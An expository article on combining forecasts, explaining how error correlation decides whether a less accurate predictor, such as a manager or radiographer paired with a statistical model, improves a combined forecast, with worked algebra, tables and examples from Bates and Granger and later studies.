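# Error correlation and why a less accurate predictor can still improve a combined forecast

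## The question and the terms it needs

Forecast combination merges two or more predictions of the same quantity into one, most simply by averaging them. Economists, meteorologists and business planners have used it for decades. Its best-known result is that adding a less accurate forecast to a more accurate one can produce a better forecast than the more accurate one alone, if the two tend to be wrong in different ways. This matters in the common situation where people work alongside a statistical model that predicts more accurately than they do, and someone has to decide whether their predictions are still worth collecting.

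Weinberg (1986), in *Arts Plan*, studied a system that managers used to forecast attendance when planning a schedule of arts performances. The system used regression, a formula fitted to past events, and managers could accept or revise its forecasts. Armstrong (2001), in *Combining Forecasts*, gives the results for 15 events in 1977 and 1978. The model's forecasts missed the actual attendance by 31.2% on average, the managers' by 34.8%, and the simple average of the two by 28.9%. Including the managers' less accurate forecasts therefore reduced the error by 2.3 percentage points compared with using the model alone. Fifteen events are a small sample, but they show the pattern that needs explaining.

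### How two sets of errors can offset each other

A forecast error is the outcome minus the forecast, so a positive error means the forecast was too low. The table below uses invented figures for six concerts, for which a model and a manager each forecast ticket sales.

| Concert | Tickets sold | Model's forecast | Model's error | Manager's forecast | Manager's error | Error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
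| 1 | 500 | 440 | +60 | 420 | +80 | +70 |
| 2 | 350 | 400 | −50 | 320 | +30 | −10 |
| 3 | 420 | 450 | −30 | 390 | +30 | 0 |
| 4 | 610 | 570 | +40 | 650 | −40 | 0 |
| 5 | 280 | 310 | −30 | 340 | −60 | −45 |
| 6 | 460 | 450 | +10 | 500 | −40 | −15 |
| Mean squared error | | | 1,600 | | 2,500 | 1,208 |

The mean squared error (MSE) is the average of the squared errors. Squaring removes the sign and makes one large miss count for more than several small ones. The manager has a higher MSE than the model, yet the average of their forecasts has a lower MSE than either. At concerts 1, 5 and 6, the average is further from actual sales than the model's forecast. Its whole advantage comes from the other three concerts, where the two forecasts fell on opposite sides of actual sales.

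Error correlation, written ρ, measures how far the two sets of errors move together, on a scale from −1 to 1. The error covariance is the average, over the six concerts, of the model's error times the manager's error, which is about 367. Dividing this by both error standard deviations, 40 and 50 tickets (the square roots of the mean squared errors), gives a correlation of about 0.18, so the errors move together only slightly. If the manager's error were instead always 1.25 times the model's, each forecaster would be as accurate as before, with the manager's mean squared error still 2,500, but the correlation would be 1. The average of the two forecasts would then have a mean squared error of 2,025, which is worse than the model's.

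Both forecasters in the table have zero bias, meaning that their errors average to zero. Suppose instead that the manager added 30 tickets to every forecast. Every error would fall by 30, and the mean squared error would rise to 3,400, the sum of the squared bias (900) and the error variance (2,500), which measures the spread of the errors around their own average. The error correlation would not change. Averaging with the model would still reduce the mean squared error, to 1,433, but subtracting the 30 tickets first would reduce it further. Bias is therefore separate from correlation, and anyone who has a forecaster's past record can correct a steady bias without a second forecaster.

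The same measures apply to yes-or-no events when the forecast is a probability. If someone gives rain a 70% chance and it rains, the error is 0.3 and the squared error is 0.09. The mean squared error of such forecasts is called the Brier score.

### Three questions that people run together

Three questions are easily confused: which predictor is more accurate, whether the weaker one adds anything to a combined forecast, and whether a person or a rule should do the combining. Comparing the two predictors' mean squared errors answers only the first.

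The answers can differ, as they did for the arts managers. The managers had the model's forecast and could revise it using what they knew, so their forecasts were already combinations of a sort. Their revised forecasts were less accurate than the model's, but averaging the two improved on the model. Averaging a revised forecast with the original is arithmetically the same as keeping half of the revision, so the most likely explanation is that the managers knew something useful but moved the forecast too far. A study would have missed this if it had only compared the managers with the model, or only tested whether managers improve a model's forecasts when they are free to change them.

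Stern, a meteorologist at Australia's Bureau of Meteorology, made a similar distinction in weather forecasting. He thought computer-generated forecasts alone could not fully replicate human forecasters' decision-making, and forecasters alone could not make the best use of computer guidance. He asked whether forecasters might in future supply one input to a system that combines human and automated predictions by rule. Armstrong also favours combining forecasts by rule, partly because people who choose the weights themselves can introduce their biases, but the evidence he reviews is mixed. In a laboratory study by Fischer and Harvey, people weighting four forecasters did worse than a simple average when they had poor feedback about the forecasters' accuracy, and better when they had good feedback.

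Whether a second forecaster "adds something" also depends on what the combination is compared with. Across 30 empirical comparisons, Armstrong found that an equally weighted combination had about 12.5% less error on average than the typical individual forecast. Beating the best individual forecast is harder, though he reports that combinations sometimes did so under ideal conditions. The sense of complementarity that matters for a person and a model sets this harder test, since the combination must be more accurate than either alone.

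### Two lines of research

The comparison of experts with formulas goes back to the American psychologist Paul Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. About twenty studies then compared clinicians' informal judgment with a statistical rule, and in every one the rule did as well or better, even though many of the rules were far from optimal. Jack Sawyer, who reviewed this literature in 1966, separated gathering information from combining it. He concluded that a clinician's impressions could be a useful input to a formula even where the clinician should not weigh the inputs. Robyn Dawes showed in the 1970s that formulas with very crude weights, even equal ones, often predicted better than experts did. A related technique, which psychologists called bootstrapping, fits a formula to an expert's own past judgments. According to *Combining forecasts* (Clemen, 1989), the formula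 almost always predicted new cases better than the expert it imitated. A 2025 meta-analysis by Viljoen and colleagues, *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments*, supports the general finding. Across 31 studies and 45,673 judgments of the risk that someone would offend, structured tools predicted offending significantly better than unstructured judgment.

The other line of research combines forecasts instead of choosing one. Clemen traces it to Laplace, who in 1818 worked out how to combine two estimates of the same quantity. In 1963 George Barnard averaged two statistical forecasts of world airline traffic and found that the average had a smaller error variance than either. A combination weight is the share that a forecast gets in the combined forecast, so Barnard's weights were one half each. John Bates and Clive Granger made the key advance in 1969 with *The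 Combination of Forecasts*, which also used airline data. They let the weights differ and set them from each forecast's past errors.

Another of their examples combines two forecasts of the annual output of Britain's gas, electricity and water industries from 1950 to 1965, one from a straight trend line and one from an exponential trend. *Sir Clive W.J. Granger’s Contributions to Forecasting* (Clements, 2017) reports a recalculation in which the squared errors summed to 263.3 for the straight line and 84.4 for the exponential. Although the straight line's total was about three times as large, a combination that gave it a weight of 0.16 had a sum of 78.8, lower than either forecast alone.

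The exponential curve tended to forecast too high, while the straight line tended to forecast too low, and far too low towards the end. Much of the straight line's contribution therefore came from offsetting the exponential curve's bias. In the recalculation, correcting the exponential forecasts for their own past average error, using only what a forecaster would have known at the time, reduced the sum to 77.0 without the straight line. Once both forecasts were corrected this way, every mixture that gave each a positive weight did worse than the corrected exponential alone. A person who seems to improve a model may likewise only be offsetting its bias, in which case adding a constant to the model's output would work as well. The weight of 0.16 was also calculated from all sixteen years of errors, which nobody had in 1950.

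The two lines of research are compatible. A formula can beat an expert, as Meehl's successors kept finding, and the expert's forecast can still improve the formula's. In 1990, Robert Blattberg and Stephen Hoch combined the two kinds of forecast in *Database Models and Managerial Intuition*. In five business forecasting situations, a combination of model and manager always did better than either alone. It raised R², the share of the variation in outcomes that the forecasts accounted for, by an average of 0.09, or 16%, over the better of the two.

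It is less clear what the manager contributes. Blattberg and Hoch tried to isolate intuition, the part of a manager's forecast that lies outside the model. In *Averaging Model Forecasts and Expert Forecasts* (2011), Philip Hans Franses noted that experts' sales forecasts tend to be biased yet can improve an average. He proposed that an expert's forecast consists of an implicit formula and an intuitive remainder, and that the average can gain from the formula when the formula dominates the intuition. An illustration with 1,221 cases supported his proposal. If he is right about a given company, it could write down its experts' implicit formula and get much of the benefit without asking them each time.

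### Two meanings of independence

Advice on combining forecasts nearly always calls for independent ones, but "independent" has two meanings. In *Independent Opinions?*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013) distinguish causal independence, where people's opinions do not affect one another, from probabilistic independence, where the opinions are not correlated. Two causally independent opinions can still have correlated errors because something else influences both. In their example, if sunny weather makes every juror more lenient, the jurors' verdicts will lean the same way even when no juror has spoken to another.

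In forecasting, the common influence is usually evidence. Suppose the concert hall's manager writes down a forecast before looking at the model's, which makes it an independent-first judgment. Both forecasts rely heavily on advance bookings, which a fault in the booking website has held down for a week. Both will be too low by similar amounts, although the manager had not seen the model's. Information overlap is the share of evidence that two predictions have in common. Two forecasts can share errors even without overlap. If an unforeseeable snowstorm keeps the audience at home, both forecasts will be too high, and this irreducible noise raises the error correlation however differently the two forecasters work.

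Correlation between the errors of two forecasts, which is the correlation that remains after accounting for the outcome, limits the value of combining them. Agreement between the forecasts is not itself a problem. A competent model and a competent manager will both forecast high sales for a famous soloist and low sales for an obscure one, so their forecasts will correlate because both track actual sales.

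Someone can also see the model's forecast, which is called exposure, and still make errors that are independent of the model's. A manager may use the forecast to work out what the model has left out, such as a rival event on the same evening, and correct for that alone. But exposure can also lead people to copy the model, which makes their errors more like the model's. Exposure describes only the procedure, so the correlation between errors has to be measured separately.

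Armstrong writes that negatively related errors are rare and that forecasts are almost always positively correlated, often highly so. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) attributes this to forecasters mostly drawing on overlapping information and using similar methods. The remedy is to vary the data or the method, which gives a person paired with a model a natural advantage. Armstrong describes a study by Lobo and Nair of quarterly earnings forecasts for 96 firms. Combining two sets of analysts' judgments reduced the percentage error by 0.6%, and combining two statistical extrapolations reduced it by 2.1%. Combining a judgment with an extrapolation reduced it the most, by 5.2%. The baseline was again the average of the components, so these figures do not establish complementarity.

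### What each kind of evidence can establish

Researchers can calculate the exact gain or loss from combining two sets of predictions if they know the size of each set's errors and the correlation between them. To measure these for doctors, judges or sales managers, they need side-by-side comparisons, in which people and a model predict the same cases separately and someone scores both against the outcomes.

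A researcher who has separate predictions from people and the model can also apply a combining rule afterward and check whether it would have beaten the model. This directly tests whether the weaker predictor adds anything, provided the researcher sets the weights on different cases from those used to score the result. It doesn't show how the same people would have behaved if they had seen the model's answer. Experiments can show this by randomizing who sees the answer and when, though volunteers on a short task may not behave like professionals with years of practice and something at stake.

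Workplace records cover professionals making decisions with real stakes. They are harder to interpret because people choose which of a model's outputs to override and often know things that aren't recorded. Sometimes the decision also prevents anyone from observing the outcome. For example, when a judge detains a defendant, nobody learns whether that person would have come back for trial.

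## How error correlation sets the value of a weaker numerical forecast

Suppose a company has two forecasts of next month's sales, one from its econometric model and one that adds up its regional sales managers' estimates. A teaching note, *Combination of Forecasts*, uses this case to introduce the algebra, which is the same for any two numerical forecasts of one quantity. Let f₁ be the stronger forecast and f₂ the weaker, with errors e₁ and e₂. The errors have standard deviations σ₁ < σ₂, correlation ρ, and covariance c = ρσ₁σ₂. Assume for now that both forecasts are unbiased, so their mean squared errors equal their error variances, σ₁² and σ₂².

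### The best weight on the weaker forecast

If the weaker forecast gets a weight of w and the stronger one gets the rest, the combined forecast is

f₁ + w(f₂ − f₁).

Combining therefore means starting from the stronger forecast and moving a fraction w of the way toward the weaker one. The difference f₂ − f₁ is the disagreement between the two. Since an error is the outcome minus the forecast, the disagreement also equals e₁ − e₂, and the error of the combined forecast is

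e₁ − w(e₁ − e₂).

Squaring this and averaging over many cases gives the combined MSE:

σ₁² − 2w(σ₁² − c) + w²(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2c).

The first term is the MSE of the stronger forecast alone. The middle term is the reduction in MSE from moving toward the weaker forecast. It depends on σ₁² − c, the covariance between the stronger forecast's error and the difference between the two forecasts, which is positive when the weaker forecast tends to lie on the same side of the stronger one as the outcome does. The last term is the increase in MSE from moving, and it depends on σ₁² + σ₂² − 2c, the variance of that difference, which is large when the weaker forecast has large errors of its own.

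The benefit grows in proportion to w, while the harm grows with w². Giving the weaker forecast a small enough weight therefore improves the combined forecast whenever σ₁² > c, however inaccurate the weaker forecast is. Its inaccuracy limits how large w can usefully be.

Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, in *The forecast combination puzzle*, plot the combined MSE as a curve. It starts at σ₁² when w is 0, ends at σ₂² when w is 1, and has a single lowest point. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero locates that point:

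best weight on the weaker forecast = (σ₁² − c) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2c).

Putting this weight back into the expression for the MSE shows how much the combination improves on the stronger forecast:

reduction in MSE = (σ₁² − c)² / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2c).

The denominator in both formulas is a variance, so it is positive unless the two forecasts always agree. The best weight on the weaker forecast is therefore positive exactly when c is smaller than σ₁². Dividing both sides of this inequality by σ₁σ₂ shows that the error correlation ρ must be below σ₁/σ₂.

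In this example, the stronger forecast has an error standard deviation of 10 and the weaker one has 15. Their individual MSEs are 100 and 225, and σ₁/σ₂ is 2/3. The table shows the result of combining them at different error correlations.

| Error correlation ρ | Best weight on the weaker forecast | MSE at the best weight | MSE of a 50/50 average |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0.35 | 49 | 59 |
| 0 | 0.31 | 69 | 81 |
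| 0.3 | 0.23 | 87 | 104 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 96 | 119 |
| 2/3 | 0 | 100 | 131 |
| 0.8 | −0.24 | 95 | 141 |
| 0.9 | −0.64 | 78 | 149 |

When errors are uncorrelated, adding a forecast whose MSE is more than twice as large still reduces the stronger forecast's MSE by 31%. As ρ rises, the gain falls faster than the weight because the numerator in the formula for the gain is squared. At ρ = 0.5, the best weight is still almost half its value at ρ = 0, but the gain is only about a ninth as large. A weaker forecast can therefore have a noticeable best weight but improve accuracy very little. In practice, σ₁, σ₂ and ρ must be estimated from past errors, and inaccurate estimates can easily cancel a gain as small as the 4% at ρ = 0.5.

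The formula for the best weight, from Bates and Granger's *The Combination of Forecasts*, assumes that the error variances stay constant over time, as Wang and colleagues point out. It also assumes that the user cares about squared errors. Wang and colleagues describe work by Elliott and Timmermann showing that the best weights can change considerably when the errors are skewed and errors in one direction do more harm than errors in the other. A theatre that loses more from turning people away than from empty seats might therefore want different weights from the ones here.

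### Why the best weight can be negative

At ρ = 2/3 in the example, adding the weaker forecast to the stronger one has no benefit. The ratio c/σ₁² measures how much of the stronger forecast's error the weaker one repeats on average, and here it is exactly 1. The weaker forecast therefore has all of the stronger one's error plus some unrelated error. The two forecasts differ only by this unrelated error, which gives no information about where the outcome lies. Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023), in *Too similar to combine?*, give this as a case where ignoring the weaker forecast is best.

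When ρ is below 2/3, the weaker forecast repeats less than all of the stronger one's error, so moving toward it cancels part of that error. Above 2/3, the weaker forecast tends to miss in the same direction by more. At ρ = 0.8, for example, the ratio is 1.2, so when the stronger forecast is 10 too low, the weaker one is 12 too low on average. If the weaker forecast is below the stronger one, both are then probably too low, and giving the weaker one a negative weight corrects for this by moving the combined forecast up from the stronger one.

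The extreme case is ρ = 1, where the weaker forecast's error is always 1.5 times the stronger one's. Suppose the stronger forecast is 100 and the weaker one 95. The extra error of 5 must be half of the stronger forecast's error, so that error is 10 and the outcome will be 110. The formula gives the same answer, with a best weight of −2 on the weaker forecast: 100 − 2 × (95 − 100) = 110. The combined forecast has no error, even though the weaker forecaster has no information that the stronger one lacks.

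Such gains are fragile. Radchenko and colleagues show that when two forecasts of similar accuracy have almost perfectly correlated errors, small changes in the inputs to the weight calculation produce large changes in the best weight. With error standard deviations of 10 and 10.5, the best weight on the weaker forecast is 0.02 at a correlation of 0.95 and −1.68 at a correlation of 0.99. Few track records are long enough to distinguish those two correlations.

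Clemen and Winkler (1986), in *Combining Economic Forecasts*, combined forecasts of US economic growth from four large econometric models. The error correlations between pairs of models ranged from 0.82 to 0.96, and the weighting formula gave some forecasts negative weights. In one case, the weights were calculated from only five quarters of data and ranged from −2.4 to 3.4. The four forecasts lay between 3.3% and 8.5%, but the combined forecast was −9.0%, while actual growth was 6.8%.

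Most researchers require weights to be nonnegative and sum to one, according to *A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging* (2025). Under that rule, a forecaster whose error correlation is above σ₁/σ₂ gets no weight. This seems the safer choice when combining a person's forecasts with a model's, because a negative weight helps only while the person keeps exaggerating the model's errors, and people may forecast differently once they learn how their answers are used.

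### When a simple average helps

Many organisations average their forecasts equally, which avoids having to estimate anything. The combined MSE is a parabola in w, the weight on the weaker forecast, so it is symmetrical around its lowest point. It equals σ₁², the stronger forecast's MSE, when w is 0 and again when w is twice the best weight. Any weight between those two values improves on the stronger forecast alone, and any larger weight gives a higher MSE. A 50/50 average therefore helps only if the best weight on the weaker forecast is more than one quarter.

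The same rule follows from the formula for the MSE of an equal average, (σ₁² + σ₂² + 2c)/4. This is below σ₁² when

σ₂² + 2c < 3σ₁².

With standard deviations of 10 and 15, the plain average has the same MSE as the stronger forecast, 100, when ρ = 0.25. At ρ = 0.3, the best weight on the weaker forecast is 0.23, just under one quarter, and the average has an MSE of 104. Someone who tested only the average would conclude that the weaker forecast was harmful, although it would lower the MSE to 87 at its best weight. In the earlier example of the model and the concert hall manager, the best weight on the manager was 0.37, and the plain average reduced the MSE by 392 out of a possible 452.

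The correlation between two forecasts' errors determines how much weaker one can be and still make their equal average more accurate than the stronger forecast alone. With uncorrelated errors, the weaker forecast's error standard deviation can be up to 1.73 times the stronger one's. The limit falls to 1.30 times at a correlation of 0.5 and 1.05 times at 0.9. If the ratio is above three, the equal average can't beat the stronger forecast at any correlation. *Combination of Forecasts* notes that when the two forecasts are equally accurate, equal weights are best at every correlation below 1.

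An equal average of two forecasts always beats the weaker one, which is useful to someone who doesn't know which is weaker. Hendry and Clements (2002), in *Pooling of Forecasts*, describe the average as insurance for this reason. They show that it can also beat both forecasts. In one of their simulations, the outcome depended on noise and two variables with a correlation of 0.75, and each of two models used only one of the variables. The models' MSEs were 0.60 and 1.14. The average had an MSE of 0.27, and weights chosen by the formula reduced it only slightly, to 0.24.

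This is because each model uses its own variable as a stand-in for the missing one. When the first variable is high relative to the second, one model usually forecasts too high and the other too low. The figures imply an error correlation of about −0.4. Negative correlations are rare among real forecasters, and the simulation favours combining because the two models share no information directly, nothing else affects the outcome apart from noise, and both variables push the outcome in the same direction.

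### What happens as the stronger forecast improves

Models tend to get better over time, while the people working with them stay about the same. If σ₁ falls while σ₂ stays at 15 and the errors remain uncorrelated, the best combination removes a smaller share of the stronger forecast's MSE. The reduction is 31% at σ₁ = 10, 10% at σ₁ = 5 (from 25 to 22.5), and 4% at σ₁ = 3 (from 9 to about 8.7). The best weight on the weaker forecast falls at the same rate, to 0.10 at σ₁ = 5 and 0.04 at σ₁ = 3.

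The weaker forecast always helps in this sequence because its errors are uncorrelated with the stronger one's. With a positive correlation it can stop helping, because it gets a positive weight only when ρ is below σ₁/σ₂. That limit falls with σ₁, from 0.67 at σ₁ = 10 to 0.33 at σ₁ = 5 and 0.20 at σ₁ = 3. A correlation of 0.3 allows a gain of 13% at σ₁ = 10 and 0.1% at σ₁ = 5, and makes the weaker forecast's best weight negative at σ₁ = 3. Equal averaging can fail even with uncorrelated errors, since at σ₁ = 5 a 50/50 average has an MSE of 62.5, 2.5 times that of the stronger forecast alone.

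A team that measured how much human forecasts added to last year's model therefore can't assume the result holds for this year's. Even if the human forecasts are as accurate as before, they may have lost most of their value in the combination. How quickly this happens depends on which errors the model has stopped making. If people also made those errors, the correlation ρ falls along with σ₁, and the human forecasts keep more of their value than they would if ρ stayed fixed.

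### Irreducible noise

Real forecast errors are often highly correlated. In *Averaging and the Optimal Combination of Forecasts*, Elliott (2011) calculated the error correlation for 1,229 pairs of forecasters who predicted US economic output in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly poll of economists. The correlation was negative for only one pair and seldom below 0.4, and the most common values were close to 1. The forecasters' error variances were also similar. Elliott attributes the high correlations partly to irreducible noise, which enters every forecaster's error.

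This noise makes a high correlation look more discouraging than it is. Write each error as the noise plus a private error that belongs to one forecaster. If N is the variance of the noise and the private errors have variances v₁ and v₂ and are independent of the noise and each other, then

σ₁² = N + v₁, σ₂² = N + v₂ and c = N.

The weaker forecast should get a positive weight when c is less than σ₁². Here that means N < N + v₁, which is true whenever the stronger forecaster makes any private error. The noise cancels from both sides of this inequality. It also cancels from the difference between the forecasts, because both miss it equally, so the best weight for the weaker forecast is v₁/(v₁ + v₂).

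Suppose two people give probabilities for yes-or-no events, each of which has either a 20% or an 80% chance of happening given everything anyone could know. Even a perfect forecaster would have a Brier score of 0.16 on these events. The stronger forecaster adds private errors with a variance of 0.01, and the weaker forecaster adds independent ones with a variance of 0.03. Their Brier scores are 0.17 and 0.19, and their error correlation is 0.89. Combining the forecasts helps even with errors this correlated, because the correlation is below the ceiling of σ₁/σ₂, which is 0.95. The best weight for the weaker forecaster is 0.25, which gives a combined score of 0.1675.

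This gain is only 1.5% of the stronger forecaster's total score, but it is 25% of the 0.01 that anyone could have improved. A reported error correlation is of little use for judging the value of a second forecaster without the two error sizes. Here a correlation of 0.89 leaves room for a gain, but in the example with standard deviations of 10 and 15, even 0.7 would be too high.

Noise also reduces the relative loss from choosing weights badly. In *Forecast Combination when Outcomes are Difficult to Predict* (2011), Elliott shows that a large common component in the errors leaves the best weights unchanged but makes the relative loss from equal averaging small. In the example, equal weights give a Brier score of 0.17, only 1.5% worse than the best weights. Without the noise, equal weights would be 33% worse. Two weighting rules can therefore have almost the same measured accuracy even when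 one achieves all of the available improvement and the other achieves none.

The weaker forecaster is useful in this example because the private errors are assumed to be independent. If both people had read the same misleading news story, their private errors would move together as well. In general, the covariance between the private errors must be less than v₁ for the weaker forecaster to help. Shared mistakes therefore weaken the case for combining the forecasts but irreducible noise does not, even though the overall error correlation reflects both.

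### Correcting bias with an intercept

The derivation assumed unbiased forecasts. If a forecast has a steady bias, adding a constant (an intercept) to the combination can remove it. Suppose the weaker forecast in the example with ρ = 0.3 is also 10 too high on average, which raises its MSE from 225 to 325. Without an intercept, the best weight on it falls from 0.23 to 0.16, and the reduction in MSE shrinks from 12.9 to 9.0. An intercept of about −2.3, which offsets the weight of 0.23 times the bias of 10, restores both the original weight and the full reduction. A bias that is steady enough to estimate is therefore no reason to discard the weaker forecast.

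In 1984, Granger and Ramanathan showed that ordinary regression can produce the combination. Regressing past outcomes on the two forecasts, with weights that must sum to one, gives the same weights as Bates and Granger's formula. They recommended going further by including an intercept and letting the weights take any values. The combined forecast is then

w₀ + w₁f₁ + w₂f₂.

Free weights can correct problems that an intercept alone can't. For example, some managers' forecasts swing more widely than sales do. The regression can shrink those swings by giving the managers' forecasts a smaller weight, without having to raise the model's weight by the same amount.

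Granger and Ramanathan wanted this method to replace the ordinary weighted average. Clemen and Winkler tested the advice on their four econometric models, using two measures of US output and four forecast horizons. The unrestricted regression had a higher MSE than a simple average of the four in six of the eight comparisons. A separate reply, *Linear constraints and the efficiency of combined forecasts* (Clemen, 1986), found small gains from restricting the weights when combining forecasts of US output. But Clemen and Winkler's forecasts showed little bias for an intercept to correct. None of their 32 average errors was significantly different from zero, and subtracting them made the combined forecasts slightly worse. An intercept is better suited to people's sales forecasts, which Franses describes as often biased.

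Hendry and Clements show that a regression with an intercept and weights that sum to one combines the two forecasts after correcting each for bias. The fair benchmark is therefore the bias-corrected version of the stronger forecast, but researchers usually compare the combination with the uncorrected forecasts.

In the earlier example of British gas, electricity and water output, the straight-line forecast's weight fell from 0.16 to −0.23 when Hendry and Clements added an intercept and fitted the combination to all sixteen years.

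### Testing whether the weaker forecast adds anything

Econometricians say that one forecast encompasses another when the second adds nothing to a combination of the two. The usual test follows from the algebra above. Collect past cases, and regress the stronger forecast's error, e₁, on the disagreement, f₂ − f₁. The slope is the covariance between the two divided by the variance of the disagreement, which is

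(σ₁² − c) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2c).

The best weight on the weaker forecast is the slope from regressing the stronger forecast's error (outcome minus forecast) on the weaker forecast minus the stronger one. If the slope is zero, the weaker forecast does not help predict the stronger one's errors, and the stronger forecast encompasses the weaker. A positive slope means that the outcome tends to fall on the weaker forecast's side of the stronger one. Including an intercept keeps a constant bias from being mistaken for useful information. The regression's R² is the proportion by which the best combination would reduce the stronger forecast's error variance.

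When a person is paired with a more accurate model, the regression shows whether the model's errors correlate with the person's disagreements with it. This works even when the person is far less accurate overall.

In the example with standard deviations of 10 and 15, the expected slope is twice its standard error with about 27 cases if ρ is 0.3, and with about 108 cases if ρ is 0.5. With fewer cases, a slope that is statistically indistinguishable from zero is weak evidence that the person has nothing to add.

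The result also applies only while conditions stay the same. Hendry and Clements describe a simple forecasting method that adds nothing to a more elaborate model in normal times. After a sudden shift in the economy, the elaborate model may keep erring in the same direction for many periods, while the simple method adapts and becomes the more accurate of the two. A forecaster who had dropped the simple method because it failed an encompassing test would not have it when it became useful. People's forecasts might likewise add little to a model's until something happens that its training data did not cover.

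### Bates and Granger's airline forecasts

Bates and Granger's paper opened with an example using two sets of monthly forecasts of airline passenger miles for 1953. One set came from exponential smoothing, which averages past values and gives recent ones more weight. The other came from a method developed by Box and Jenkins, which models how each value depends on earlier values and errors. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (Liu and Vasnev, 2026) reproduces the monthly errors. A negative error means the forecast was too high.

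| Month | Smoothing error | Box–Jenkins error | Error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 1 | −3 | −1 |
| February | 6 | −10 | −2 |
| March | 18 | 24 | 21 |
| April | 18 | 22 | 20 |
| May | 3 | −9 | −3 |
| June | −17 | −22 | −19.5 |
| July | −24 | 10 | −7 |
| August | −16 | 2 | −7 |
| September | −12 | −11 | −11.5 |
| October | −9 | −10 | −9.5 |
| November | −12 | −12 | −12 |
| December | −13 | −7 | −10 |
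| Mean squared error | 196 | 188 | 150 |

Smoothing was slightly less accurate than Box–Jenkins, yet averaging the two forecasts reduced the MSE by 20%. With error sizes this similar, smoothing should get a positive weight whenever the error correlation is below 0.98, and here it was about 0.55. The best weight on smoothing, calculated with hindsight, was 0.47, so equal weights were almost ideal.

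Twelve months are too few to establish much, and most of the disagreement between the methods came from July, when smoothing was 24 too high and Box–Jenkins was 10 too low. Without July, smoothing becomes the better method with an MSE of 162, and the average has an MSE of 159, an improvement of less than 2%. The encompassing regression is also inconclusive. Regressing the Box–Jenkins error on the disagreement, with an intercept, gives a slope of 0.53 with a standard error of 0.29, which does not show at the 5% level that smoothing added anything. The table is better read as an illustration, since the case for combining is based on the algebra and the many later comparisons.

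The errors also follow a pattern that neither method used. Both forecasts were too low in March and April and too high from September to December, so one month's error helps predict the next. Liu and Vasnev found that the errors of the average had a correlation of about 0.54 from one month to the next. They corrected each combined forecast by adding half of the previous month's error, which works like an intercept that keeps adjusting. The MSE fell from 150 to 103, a larger improvement than combining had made. They chose the correction after seeing the data, but a coefficient of around 0.5 also worked well on forecasts from the Survey of Professional Forecasters. The benefit largely disappeared for those made four quarters ahead.

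With the same correction, smoothing alone is more accurate than the corrected average. Its MSE from February to December is 100, compared with 112 for the average. Equal weights give Box–Jenkins too much influence, because smoothing is much more accurate than Box–Jenkins once both are corrected. Giving Box–Jenkins a weight of about 0.18, again chosen with hindsight, would still lower the MSE to 94.

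## When a weaker judge can change a yes-or-no decision

A weaker forecast can improve a stronger one by moving it a little. A yes-or-no decision can't move a little, so the weaker judge's opinion either reverses it or has no effect. A person can therefore have information the model lacks and still never change their joint decision.

### Two bare votes

Suppose a model and a radiographer each examine 1,000 X-rays, half of which show a fracture, and answer only "fracture" or "no fracture". The model is right 80% of the time and the radiographer 70%, on both broken and intact bones. Within each group, their mistakes are unrelated.

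| Model's answer | Radiographer's answer | X-rays with a fracture | X-rays without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture | Fracture | 280 | 30 |
| Fracture | No fracture | 120 | 70 |
| No fracture | Fracture | 70 | 120 |
| No fracture | No fracture | 30 | 280 |

Any rule for combining the two votes must choose one answer for each row, and the best choice is the answer whose column has the larger count. In every row that is the model's answer, so the best rule is right on 800 X-rays, the same as the model alone. *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) proves the same result for any two independent votes that are each right more than half the time.

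The argument holds whether or not the model's and the judge's errors are independent. If the answers they share are right more often than wrong, a rule for combining them can beat the model only by handling disagreements better. They disagree either when the model answers yes and the judge answers no, or the reverse. If false positives and false negatives are equally bad and the model is right more often in both cases, no rule beats following the model. A more accurate model must be right in most disagreements overall, but it can still be wrong in most disagreements of one kind, and there the weaker judge's yes-or-no answer alone can improve the decision.

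This can happen when the two judges' error rates differ by class. Suppose the model finds 90% of fractures and correctly clears 70% of intact bones, while the radiographer finds 90% and clears only 50%. Their overall accuracies are still 80% and 70%. The radiographer misses few fractures, so their "no fracture" is strong evidence that the bone is intact. Of the 120 X-rays that the model flags and the radiographer clears, 75 show no fracture. Following the radiographer on all 120 raises the number of correct decisions from 800 to 830.

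The weaker vote can also be useful when one kind of error is worse than the other. In the original table, a fracture is present in 20% of the X-rays that the model clears, but in 37% of those that the model clears and the radiographer flags. If missing a fracture is three times as bad as a false alarm, it is worth acting on any probability above 25%, so the radiographer's flag changes the decision on X-rays that the model clears. With each miss counted as three false alarms, the weighted error total falls from 400 for the model alone to 310 for a rule that acts when either judge reports a fracture.

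A third judge can also break a tie. If a second radiographer is also right 70% of the time, with independent errors, a majority vote of the three is right 82.6% of the time. But if the model's accuracy were 90%, the majority would be right only 86.8% of the time, because the two weaker judges would too often outvote the model when it was right. *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs* reports a similar pattern among people reading spinal images. Pooled ratings were more accurate than the best rater when the raters were about equally accurate, but less accurate when their accuracy differed too much.

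Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. *A Law of Large Numbers for Weighted Majority* gives the extreme case, in which every voter receives the same signal, so the majority is right exactly as often as a single voter, no matter how many vote.

### The log-odds rule

Instead of counting votes equally, a rule can weight each one by how much evidence it provides. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a probability of 0.8 means odds of 4. By Bayes' rule, each vote multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio, which compares how often the judge gives that answer when the truth is yes with how often the judge gives it when the truth is no. If the judges are conditionally independent, meaning that their votes are unrelated once the true answer is fixed, the ratios simply multiply:

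odds after the votes = odds before × ratio for judge 1 × ratio for judge 2 × …

For a judge who is right with probability p on both classes, a "yes" has a ratio of p/(1 − p) and a "no" has the inverse, (1 − p)/p. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each vote counts for or against with a weight of

log(p/(1 − p)),

which is the log-odds that the judge is right. Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush showed in 1982 that this weighted vote is the most accurate rule possible for independent judges of known accuracy. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) points out that it is the same rule as naive Bayes, a standard classification method in machine learning.

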